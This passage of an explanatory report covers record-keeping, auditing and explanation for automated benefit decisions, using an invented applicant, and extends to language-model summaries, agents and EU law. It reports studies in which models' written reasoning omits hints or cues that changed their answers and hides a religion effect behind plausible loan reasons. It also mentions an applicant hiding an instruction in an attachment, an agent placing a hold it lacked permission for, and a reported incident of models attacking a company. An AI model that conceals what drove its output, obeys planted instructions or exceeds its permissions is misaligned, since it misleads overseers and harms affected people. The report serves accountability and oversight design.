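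The archive needs to include the software around the model as well as the model itself. A new program might round rent differently or use a different default for a missing household size, and either could move a score that is close to the threshold across it.

### Making later changes detectable

A manager embarrassed by the 40 seconds might change the figure to 400. A hash chain makes such a change detectable. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The fingerprint of the model file in Ms A's entry is a hash. In a chain, the computer calculates each hash from the new entry and the previous hash, so every hash depends on all earlier entries.

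A toy version starts with 100. For each entry, the system multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number of seconds the official spent on the case and keeps the last three digits. Ms A's case is the second entry.

| Case | Original seconds | Original hash | Altered seconds | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier case | 95 | 795 | 95 | 795 |
| Ms A | 40 | 605 | 400 | 965 |
| Later case | 130 | 365 | 130 | 885 |

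For Ms A, 7 × 795 + 40 = 5,605, which gives 605. After the alteration, the sum is 5,965, which gives 965. The hash of the later case changes too, although nobody altered that case.

The toy rule is easy to cheat, because a forger who wrote 1,040 seconds instead of 40 would get 605 again. Real systems calculate the hash from every field of the entry, using functions such as SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different entries with the same SHA-256 hash.

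Anyone who controls the whole log can still alter an entry and recalculate every hash after it. The new chain, ending in 885, would be consistent. The city must therefore send the latest hash to someone it does not control, such as the audit office. If the audit office received 365 on the evening of 9 March and later recalculates the chain as 885, it knows that someone has changed, removed or inserted an entry. It doesn't need to hold any applicant's data for this.

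The more often the city sends the hash, the less of the record someone could rewrite undetected. With a daily deposit, they could change only that day's entries before the evening, while a yearly deposit would give a manager months to alter the record.

The chain can't prove that an entry was true when the system wrote it. It would preserve the false €1,150, and it would also preserve an invented review time if the software had recorded 400 seconds from the start. It also can't reveal a decision that the system never logged. To find missing entries, an auditor has to compare the log with a separate source, such as the city's payment accounts. If the accounts show 1,500 held payments and the log shows only 1,460, then 40 held payments are missing from the log.

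### Proving that one rule applied to everyone

Ms A may also wonder whether the city used the same model and threshold for her as for everyone else. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, use the term procedural regularity to mean that an authority fixes its rule in advance and applies it consistently. Publishing the source code would not establish this, because outsiders could not tell whether the published code was the code that ran. Publication might also expose trade secrets or help dishonest applicants avoid detection. Kroll and colleagues propose cryptographic methods that let an authority prove it followed a rule while keeping the rule secret.

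In the benefit example, the procedure would work roughly like this:

1. Before it scores any applications, the city combines its rule, including the model's weights and the threshold, with a long random number. It publishes the hash of the result. This is a cryptographic commitment, and it works like a sealed envelope, since outsiders can't read the rule and the city can't later substitute another.
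2. For each application, the city makes a second commitment to the data it used. It gives Ms A the random number for hers, so that she can check which figures it contains.
3. Along with each result, the city issues a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, produces that result.
4. Anyone can check the proof with a computer. A court can order the city to open the first commitment and show it the rule.

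A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. Your friend hides the balls behind their back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again, and you say whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you would have to guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced but hasn't learned which ball is which colour. Modern systems use mathematics to produce a comparable proof as a single file, without the repeated questions.

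Such proofs would expose a city that secretly used a threshold of 0.50 for one district. They would not have helped Ms A. The city applied its rule to the data it had, so her proof would be valid even though her registered income was false. A valid proof also does not show that the rule is lawful, so Kroll and colleagues want an oversight body to be able to examine the rule.

How practical this is depends on the model, because a proof system has to express the calculation mainly as additions and multiplications. This is easy for a logistic regression. A score exceeds 0.60 exactly when the weighted total behind it exceeds ln(0.60 ÷ 0.40) ≈ 0.405, so the proof can skip the exponential function and needs little more than one multiplication per fact and a comparison. An ordinary computer can do this in seconds.

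Large neural networks require much more computation. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 20,000 applications at one pass each would take 5,000 hours, or about seven months on a single machine. Later methods have probably reduced the time, but a language model needs roughly one pass for every word it writes, and many current models are much larger. If the supplier refused to hand over the model's weights, it would also have to produce the proofs itself.

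A benefits office can more simply give the audit office a confidential copy of the model and let the auditors rerun a sample of cases. This requires applicants to trust the audit office, whereas they could check a cryptographic proof themselves. But the auditors can also look at what the officials did, which a proof about the model doesn't cover. Cryptographic proofs are more useful when no outside body may see the model or the data.

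### Testing the records

A city may not notice gaps in its records until somebody asks for them. Cobbe and colleagues cite research suggesting that many organisations are poorly prepared to disclose information even when the law requires it. The city can check for gaps beforehand by asking an outsider, such as the audit office, to pick decisions at random and try to reconstruct each one from the records alone.

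The city and the outsider should agree beforehand on what counts as success. For Ms A's case, the outsider would have to obtain a score of 0.64 from the archived model, trace each input to its source, identify the official and find the legal basis for the hold. If any of this proved impossible, the case would count as a failure, even if an employee remembered the answer.

If the outsider rebuilds 300 decisions without a failure, they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below about 1 per cent. If 1 per cent or more of all decisions were impossible to rebuild, the chance of drawing 300 in a row that could be rebuilt would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. One failure in 300 would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6 per cent.

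The outsider should draw the sample from the payment accounts rather than the decision log, because a sample from the log can't include decisions that the system never logged. The city should not learn which cases the outsider has chosen until the archive is closed to changes, or staff could complete those records first.

The outsider would learn little about the people whose payments the city held from a sample of 300 drawn from all 20,000 applications. Only about 22 of the 300 would be held applications, and even if all 22 passed, the failure rate among held applications could still be as high as about 13 per cent. Because these decisions are the most likely to end in court, the outsider should draw a separate sample of 300 held applications. At an hour per case, checking them would take one person about eight working weeks. If many of the first 30 cases fail, the outsider can stop and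 tell the city to repair its records.

### The conflict with data protection

Ms A's log entry contains her income, her rent and the size of her household, and the city would keep such entries for everyone who applied. Cobbe and colleagues warn that records made for accountability can harm people if they leak, and that police or people running surveillance programmes may want them. Marginalised people face the greatest risk. The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. A log designed to answer every possible future question would be hard to reconcile with either duty.

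But deleting too much can also hurt the people data protection is meant to protect. If the city erased Ms A's entry after six months, she might lose the only proof that the register had been wrong. Under the GDPR, the right to have data erased does not apply where an organisation needs the data for legal claims or to meet a legal obligation. People can also require an organisation to keep data that it no longer needs if they need the data for a legal claim, so Ms A could stop the city from deleting her entry.

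She has a right to have false data corrected, so the figure in the register must change from €1,150 to €1,510. But the log should keep the old figure, because it accurately records what the model used. The city can attach a correction to the log entry so that no official mistakes €1,150 for her real income.

The city can reduce the risk in several ways and still be able to reconstruct the decision. The log can identify Ms A by a case number, with her name in a separate file that fewer people can open. The city can encrypt the entries, limit access to those who need it and record who reads them. It should log only the facts that the model and the officials used. If an applicant sends in a bank statement to prove one payment, for example, the log should leave out the rest of the statement. Officials have privacy rights too, and Ms A's entry shows how long employee number 27 spent on her case.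 The city should settle with its staff who may see such figures and for what purpose.

The city can delete entries without breaking the hash chain if it keeps them outside the chain and puts only their hashes in it. If the entries were in the chain itself, removing one would break every later link. A plain hash left behind after deletion could still reveal Ms A's income, because someone who knew the other fields could try every income up to €10,000 on a laptop until the hash matched. The system should therefore add a long random number to each entry before calculating the hash, and destroy that number together with the entry.

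The retention period can then depend on what happened in the case. The city might keep full entries for held payments until the time for appeals and any court proceedings has passed, perhaps five years. One year may be enough for undisputed payments that were made on time. Before deleting those entries, the city should let the outsider run the reconstruction test. It should also set aside a random sample for the audit office, which would otherwise have no way to estimate how many errors the model missed.

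## Tracing decisions that involve a language model or an AI agent

Unlike the city's scoring model, which uses a fixed list of facts, a language model takes text of almost any length and continues it. Anything in that text can affect what the model writes, so a log with fields for income and rent no longer covers everything that may have influenced the result.

Suppose the city gives its officials a language model to help with held applications. If the model summarises each file, it influences which facts the official sees, and an official in a hurry may see no others. If it drafts the reasons for a decision, it may include reasons the official never considered. The city could also use the model as an agent, which carries out a series of steps using other software. An agent might search the income register, request a payslip and place a hold before anyone opens the file. Rystrøm and colleagues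 point out that overseers then have to examine a process instead of a single output, and that someone must be able to intervene while it runs.

The city would probably rent the model, since few public bodies can train one. New York's MyCity chatbot, which used outside companies' models, wrongly suggested that business owners could take a cut of their workers' tips. Rystrøm and colleagues attribute the error to a lack of testing on the local task. They add that with rented models it is hard to tell whether a fault comes from the training data, the model's design or the instructions the user's organisation wrote.

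### What to record when a model summarises a file

The following entry, again with invented details, belongs to a model that summarises Ms A's file for the official.

| Field | Entry | What a reviewer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, supplier and host | Whether the city had tested this version |
| Instructions | File 9, approved 20 February 2026: summarise in at most three sentences | Whether the city asked for both income figures |
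| Documents | Application form and register extract, stored as the model received them | Whether the declared income reached the model |
| Tool calls | Income register searched on 9 March 2026 at 02:15; result €1,150 | What the model looked up, and what came back |
| Settings | Temperature 0, at most 100 words | How much chance was involved |
| Output | "Monthly income €1,150. The form gives a different figure. Rent €640, household of two." | What the official could read |
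| Official's changes | Staff number 27 deleted the second sentence at 09:02:38 | Which words came from a person |

The model had both income figures but presented the register's figure as Ms A's income. It mentioned a difference, but the official removed that warning. If the city had kept only the edited summary, a reviewer would have blamed the model for missing the difference.

The record of instructions has to include any that the supplier adds and the official cannot see. The record of documents has to contain the exact text the model received, because many systems pass it only selected passages of a long file. A dishonest applicant could also hide a line in an attachment instructing the model to recommend payment, and a reviewer would find it only in a copy of that text. When the model drafts reasons, the city should keep both the draft and the final letter. All these entries need the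 same protection against alteration and the same retention periods as the rest of the decision log.

### Why the same input can give a different output

A court-appointed expert can rerun the scoring model on Ms A's data and get 0.64 again, but rerunning a language model may produce a different summary.

A language model writes in short pieces called tokens. For each one, it calculates a score for every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that the software then picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities, and that a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If z is a token's score and T is the temperature, the token's probability is e^(z/T) divided by the sum of e^(z/T) over all possible tokens. Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely, and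 at zero the software picks that token.

Lowering a language model's temperature makes its output more stable without making it more accurate. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, the model follows the words "Monthly income" with the false figure "€1,150" with a probability of 0.6 and the correct figure "€1,510" with a probability of 0.4, treating each figure as one token. About 60 of 100 summaries would contain the false figure. At a temperature of 0.5, about 69 would contain it, and at zero all of them would.

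Even at a temperature of zero, outputs can vary because computers round numbers. A computer that kept only three significant digits would calculate 1,000 + 4 + 4 as 1,000 if it worked from the left, because it would round 1,004 down each time. If it added the two fours first, it would get 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model needs billions of additions. The company hosting the model processes many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the chips add. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which identified this as a main reason hosted models' outputs vary. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model selects, and all the later text builds on that choice.

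*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation across chips and batch sizes was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Accounts differ on how much this changes results, even when they cite the same researchers. *M-GATE* (2026) puts the effect of repeated runs on accuracy at a few percentage points, while *Stochastic CHAOS* refers to double-digit swings. In other conditions there may be no variation. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) repeated 1,264 choices by small open models with unchanged input at the most deterministic setting, and none changed. Special software can make outputs identical whatever the batch, so the city could ask its supplier for it.

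The host may also update a model without changing its name. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested the model DeepSeek-R1 through an online service and got very different results from an earlier study. Young had stored the model's name, the provider, the time and the full output of every run, but could not rule out that the model had changed between the two studies.

The city therefore has to store the output itself. If an expert reran the model in 2028, the new summary would not prove what the official saw in 2026, even if it contained both income figures or was identical to the original. Reruns are more useful for finding out how typical an output was. If the expert ran the stored input 200 times and 130 summaries gave €1,150 as Ms A's income, the city would have to look for the same mistake in other files. If only two summaries gave that figure, the mistake was probably rare.

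### Whether written reasoning shows why the model decided

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Storing this text would give the city a convenient record of why the model recommended something, if the text is reliable. Researchers test its reliability by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint.

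Young reports that in a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of such cases, and that of DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 per cent, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that DeepSeek-R1 may have been updated, that the new hints were more explicit, and that the model judging the answers applied a broader definition of acknowledgement. None of these rates is exact, since another way of classifying the same texts raised the overall figure to 82.6 per cent.

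How often the reasoning acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. The rate was 79.4 per cent for a supposedly stolen answer key, but only 53.9 per cent for an expert's opinion. In the city's files, a colleague's note that an application looks suspicious would resemble the expert's opinion.

A simple keyword search found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suspects that models suppress the information, but the models were asked only to choose an answer, so short replies without reasons are to be expected. Either way, a city that stored only the final answers would lose most mentions of what had influenced them.

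In an office, a document is more likely to influence a model's answer than the wording of the official's question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of influence in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, using 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. They asked about matters such as whether a county should resettle refugees, and placed the same signs of the user's political or moral views either in the user's message or in material that a tool returned, such as emails. When an answer followed those views, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to adapt to them.

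In all 15 models, the reasoning recorded the cue's influence less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The share of all cases in which the influence goes unrecorded is the share of answers that follow the cue multiplied by the share of those answers with no record of it. If half the answers follow the cue and the reasoning records this in 40 per cent of them, the influence goes unrecorded in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 per cent of all cases. An instruction to name sources narrowed the gap in seven models, but sometimes only because their reasoning became less complete about cues in the user's message.

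The problem seems smaller on ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) describes asking models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some gave plausible arguments for answering yes to both questions, or no to both. The rate of such contradictions reached 13 per cent for some commercial models but was only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.

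Larger models may also explain themselves better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), researchers asked models to edit an input so that the model's own result would change, and larger models succeeded more often. Young found almost no link between a model's size and whether it mentions a hint, but that is a different ability. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit models' self-explanations, and warns that asking for an explanation may change the decision.

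The city should still keep the model's reasoning. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) describes how OpenAI and outside evaluators investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face. According to the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened. Part of the reasoning in OpenAI's newer Astra model is no longer in natural language, though OpenAI told critics that it had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. The city's log should therefore note whether the supplier provided the full reasoning, a summary or nothing.

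### What caused a result and what would justify it

A language model's explanation may be enough to justify a decision in law and still leave out what caused it. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models decide on job, loan and university applications, varying one detail at a time. One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one on the stated ground that the applicant's debts were too high for their income, and approved the other on the ground that good credit outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision had changed.

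A lawyer who read only the rejection would see nothing wrong with it, because heavy debt is a proper reason to refuse a loan. But a public authority that let religion change the outcome would violate administrative law, which forbids considering irrelevant factors. The effect amounts to about 93 extra approvals in 2,500, and the researchers found it only because they compared pairs of applications. The applications were synthetic and the models were from 2025, so the size of the effect may be different in a real office.

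Conversely, a text may describe the cause correctly without justifying the result. The model might write that it recommends holding Ms A's payment because people who change jobs often make mistakes. This could be what influenced the recommendation, but the benefit rules do not list it as a reason for withholding money.

As with the scoring model, a reviewer can test what caused a result by changing one detail and running the model again. Rastogi asked models to choose between short profiles, for example of films, and to name what a rejected profile lacked. Rastogi then added the missing fact to that profile and asked again. As a control, Rastogi added an unrelated sentence of similar length instead. In one group of three models, cases where only the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected profile were about 3.6 times as common as cases where only the unrelated sentence did. The stated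 reason therefore seems to have had some influence, but a second group of models did not show the effect clearly.

About 32 per cent of the specific reasons in Rastogi's study were false, because the model described a fact as missing when it was in the profile. The city can catch this kind of error without investigating causes. If the model writes that Ms A sent no payslip, the official can look for one in the file.

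*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) examined reasoning text step by step for 100 questions, with and without a cue that suggested the answer. With the cue, far fewer of the written steps affected the result, although the texts contained about as many steps. This happened even when the model gave the same answer both times. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) found that when the reasoning explicitly rejected an influence, the median effect of that influence was zero. When the reasoning did not mention the influence, the effect could still be strong in an individual case. A court usually has to decide an individual case, so it cannot treat a chain of thought as proof of what caused the decision. Storing a chain of thought also does not fulfil the city's own legal duty to give reasons.

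### Tracing responsibility through a chain of agents

One decision may pass through several agents that belong to different organisations. Rystrøm and colleagues describe Estonia's plan for its public chatbot, Bürokratt, to coordinate the agents of different government agencies. If something goes wrong, each organisation can truthfully say that it controlled only part of the process.

To make the chain traceable, every agent needs its own identity, made up of a name, a version and the organisation that runs it. If an agent logs in with the account of an official, such as staff number 27, the log will attribute the agent's actions to that person. Each permission should be recorded with who granted it, what it allows, which case it covers and when it expires. An agent that hands work to another should be able to pass on only the permissions it has. The city's case agent may propose a hold but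 not place one, so it can't authorise another agent to place one.

Entries in the different organisations' logs also have to be linked. Clocks differ between computers, so matching entries by time is unreliable. Each entry should instead record the case number, the step's own number and the number of the step that started it. The table shows what such a chain of steps would look like if the city used several agents to prepare Ms A's case.

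| Step | Started by | Who acted | Permission | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New application | City's case agent | From the benefits manager: read the file, propose a hold | Requested an income check and a summary |
| 2 | Step 1 | Register office's agent | From the city: look up income for this case only | Returned €1,150 |
| 3 | Step 1 | Supplier's summary agent | From the case agent: read this file only | Wrote "Monthly income €1,150" and left out the form's figure |
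| 4 | Step 3 | City's case agent | As in step 1 | Proposed a hold |
| 5 | Step 4 | Staff number 27 | From the city: decide on holds | Confirmed it |

A reviewer who works back from the hold finds several weaknesses. The register office supplied a false figure, the supplier's agent left out the correct one, and the city let its case agent rely on the summary alone. The official then confirmed the proposal. The reviewer can see the omission in step 3 only because the log contains what one agent passed to the next, and not just the final proposal.

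If the case agent had placed the hold itself, the log would show an action that the agent was not permitted to take. The payment software should have blocked that action, so the city would have to fix both the software and the agent.

Linked logs provide evidence of who did what, but they do not determine who has to answer for it. The city still answers to Ms A, as it does when it buys software, and its contracts determine whether the supplier has to pay for the damage.

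### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and it is still not publicly clear whether a language model contributed to the decision. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the US airstrike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*. The article also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled military system, had recommended the site as a target. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time.

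The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Amodei said that a human makes the final decision. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision. If so, investigators would still need the model version, the intelligence it received, its output and the record of who approved the target to establish what the system had shown that person.

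The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that an investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike. It also relays CNN's report that the Pentagon delayed the intelligence review. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The Pentagon had not done so by 26 November, according to Newsweek, so no published official finding establishes what part Claude or Maven played.

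## Giving reasons to the person affected

A court can order the city to produce its decision log, but most applicants will see only a letter. If the letter gives too little information, Ms A may never learn that she has grounds to object, however good the city's records are. In the European Union, data-protection law, the AI Act and national administrative law all require some explanation. The leading judgment on the data-protection requirement arose from a case about a phone contract.

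### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that because of trade secrets it did not have to tell her more than it already had. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), CK had received a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had been given equal weight.

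In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough. The company disclosed nothing more, yet the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had complied. CK took the matter to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed four things as a minimum:

- the personal data about CK that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
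- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value assigned to CK for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as age bands

The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of the scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the other information. The Vienna court saw clear signs that a check was necessary, because the information CK had received suggested that her credit was very good, while the actual profile treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

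The Vienna court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the GDPR requires. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Other language versions use words that mean "useful" (Dutch) or "relevant" (Romanian), and the Court treated these meanings as complementary. It also looked at the purpose of the right, which is to let people give their view of a decision and contest it. In February 2025, it ruled that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, in a concise and intelligible form. She was also entitled to see the real profile and to learn why it differed from the result the company had given her.

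The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because people cannot readily understand either. A company must still explain its system, however complicated it is. The national court may accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

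If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law normally denied access when it would endanger a trade secret. The Court ruled this out because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

A short explanation is easier to read than a formula but harder to check. CK could have had someone recalculate her score from the formula and her own data, but if she gets only two paragraphs of plain language, she has to trust the company or ask an authority to compare its explanation with its records. The Court dealt separately with errors in the data, which people can find through their general right to see the data held about them.

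Ms A has that general right whoever decided her case. The right to an explanation of the logic covers at least decisions based solely on automated processing, and the city would argue that hers was not one because an official confirmed the hold. That argument has been weaker since the 2023 SCHUFA judgment, in which the Court interpreted "decision" broadly for credit scores.

### Article 86 and the duty to give reasons

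Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a human makes based on a system's output. The system must be listed as high-risk in Annex III, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give that person "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right. In Ms A's case, the city would have to explain that a score led to the hold, that an official confirmed it, and that the difference between her two incomes was the main element.

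It is less clear when people can start to use this right. The European Commission's *Article 86*, an online edition of the amended text, places the right in Chapter IX, among the remedies. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the Digital Omnibus, postpones parts of Chapter III but not Article 86, so the right formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But it also postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A city could therefore argue that no benefit model legally counts as high-risk before December 2027, and that an older model may fall outside the Act until 2030. An applicant could reply that legislators who wanted to postpone the right would have listed it among the postponed provisions. Ms A could not have relied on the right either way, because the city sent her letter in March 2026, before it began to apply.

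Administrative law has long required authorities to give reasons for their decisions, whatever technology they use. The duty developed because people could not challenge a decision in court without knowing the grounds for it. Olsen and colleagues add that the duty also makes officials test the facts against the law before they decide, and makes appeals easier to handle.

They argue that computer-aided decisions should meet the same standard as human ones and no higher. To check this, they propose an "administrative Turing test", in which an authority may use a system's decisions only if a caseworker cannot immediately tell them from human ones. The test could stop badly reasoned letters from being sent. But it would not have caught the mistake about Ms A, because an official who trusted the register would have written much the same letter, including the wrong figure. A language model can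 also write reasons that look lawful but omit what changed its answer. The human standard is therefore a sensible minimum for the letter, but people also need to see the data behind it.

A Dutch bill to strengthen the General Administrative Law Act, still pending in August 2025, would make the duty more specific (PONT Data&Privacy, *Bill strengthening safeguard function Awb*, 2025). Authorities would have to explain in understandable language how they reached a decision and what it means for the person affected. Each decision would include contact details, and after a fully automated decision people could reach an official who knows the subject and can open the file. People could inspect the documents while drafting an objection, and authorities would have more room to correct obvious errors quickly.

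The bill would also require authorities to hear people before making some financial decisions that are now exempt, if the people affected could not foresee the decision and it was likely to reduce their spending power significantly. A hearing might help Ms A more than any letter, because she could correct the figure before her rent was due.

PONT's commentary calls it regrettable that the bill's explanatory memorandum links the contact details to automated decisions but does not do the same for the duty to give comprehensible reasons. The commentary argues that reasons based on an algorithm remain incomprehensible unless the authority explains how the algorithm works. Dutch courts have already used general principles to demand transparency about algorithms, as in the AERIUS ruling.

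### Counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors

The city could describe what its model did using one of several explanation methods that change the inputs and observe how the output changes, without examining the model's internal workings. The examples below use the logistic regression introduced earlier, in which a larger difference between Ms A's two incomes raises her score.

A **counterfactual explanation** states which changes in the input would have led to a different result. A program usually searches for the smallest such change. The model holds payment for someone like Ms A once her incomes differ by roughly €320, so the city could write that it would have paid her if the difference had been €315 or less.

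LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) scores many slightly altered copies of an application and fits a simple linear formula to the results. For income differences of €340, €360 and €380, the model gives scores of about 0.621, 0.638 and 0.656. For applications close to Ms A's, the fitted formula would therefore add roughly 0.09 to the score for another €100 of difference.

**Anchors** are conditions that are enough to keep the result the same. To find them, the program keeps one or two facts fixed and varies the others. If the model still held 96 of 100 altered copies in which the income difference stayed above €350, "difference above €350" would be an anchor with a precision of 0.96.

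All three explanations describe the model correctly, but none shows that the register is wrong. Ms A would learn from the counterfactual that two figures differed, but she would not see the €1,150 and might assume she had filled in the form incorrectly. The search for the smallest change could even produce bad advice. If she had declared €1,465, the difference would have been €315 and the city would have paid her, but her declaration would have been false.

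### What it means for a decision to be wrong

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König ask what a person would have to show to get a decision reversed. They start with a variable, Y, that the decision-maker wants to know but cannot observe. For the city, Y is 1 if an application contains an error and 0 if it does not.

- A decision is **normatively correct** if it matches Y. The city should hold applications with errors and pay the others.
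- A decision is **epistemically correct** if it follows from the true probability of an error, given the person's true facts. If x stands for those facts and τ for the threshold, the city should hold payment when P(Y = 1 | X = x) > τ. Here τ is 0.60.
- The **actual decision** relies on the model's estimate of that probability and on the facts as recorded, and either may be wrong.

"Normatively correct" refers to the decision-maker's own aims, which need not be good. The definitions therefore do not help people who object to the threshold or to scoring itself. But most disputes never reach a court, and in a negotiation it helps to show that an authority has failed to meet its own standard.

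Even with a perfect model, the city would hold some payments it should not. If 100 applicants each had a true error probability of 0.70, about 30 of them would have made no mistake. Holding all 100 payments would be epistemically correct but normatively wrong in those 30 cases. Some of the city's 450 wrong holds may be like this. Ms A's hold was wrong in both senses, because her application contained no error and, if the model is accurate, her true facts gave an error probability of only 0.31.

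Freiesleben and his co-authors then distinguish four levels of fault that a person might be able to show. The table starts with the level that gives the strongest grounds for reversal.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges the fact that matters, such as whether there is an error | Facts the model ignored that overrule its result |
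| Epistemic contestability | The decision does not follow from the person's true facts | Wrong input values, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly in this case or a similar one | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong in this case or a similar one | A LIME result that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

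Standard explanations reach only the two lowest levels. In one example, based on German credit data, a model refused an applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved 1,382. A LIME explanation also showed that asking for more money improved the applicant's chances. Both results contradict common sense, so the model must be wrong somewhere, but the mistake may be approving the larger loan rather than refusing the smaller one. The model was deliberately overfitted and was right in 68 per cent of test cases, slightly less often than if it had approved everyone, so lenders' real models should produce fewer such oddities.

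An example adapted from their proof shows why an applicant who finds a fault in the model cannot conclude that the refusal was wrong. Suppose a bank wants to lend only to people whose probability of repaying exceeds 0.5, and a single measure, x, equals that probability. The bank's model wrongly calculates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.5, and as 2 − 2x otherwise. An applicant with x = 0.20 gets a score of 0.40 and is refused. A counterfactual shows that with x = 0.26 the score would have been 0.52 and the bank would have lent. This exposes a fault in the model, because the bank should not lend to someone with a 0.26 probability of repaying. But the bank was right to refuse the applicant, whose probability was 0.20.

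LIME proves even less. For an applicant with x = 0.60, it would show the score falling as x rises, which is the wrong direction. But the model gives this applicant a score of 0.80, and the bank is right to lend.

Even these weak conclusions depend on the rule of thumb that similar applicants should get similar results, which does not always hold. A bank, for example, has a good reason to lend to an 18-year-old and refuse a 17-year-old.

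### Evidence that can reverse a decision

Freiesleben and his co-authors identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. The first is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make many choices that the data do not determine, including random ones, and different choices could have produced a different model that performs just as well. Suppose the city trained 100 such models, and 70 would hold an applicant's payment while 30 would release it. If holding is correct, 30 per cent of the models are wrong, and if releasing is correct, 70 per cent are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about this applicant.

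That minimum cannot exceed 50 per cent, because it is the smaller of the two shares. Disagreement is therefore a better reason to review a decision than to reverse it automatically, unless the authority has decided not to withhold money when the result is so arbitrary. Checking for disagreement would also have done little for Ms A, because the calculation assumes correct input data. If 100 models had all received the false €1,150, they might all have produced the same result, which was to hold her payment.

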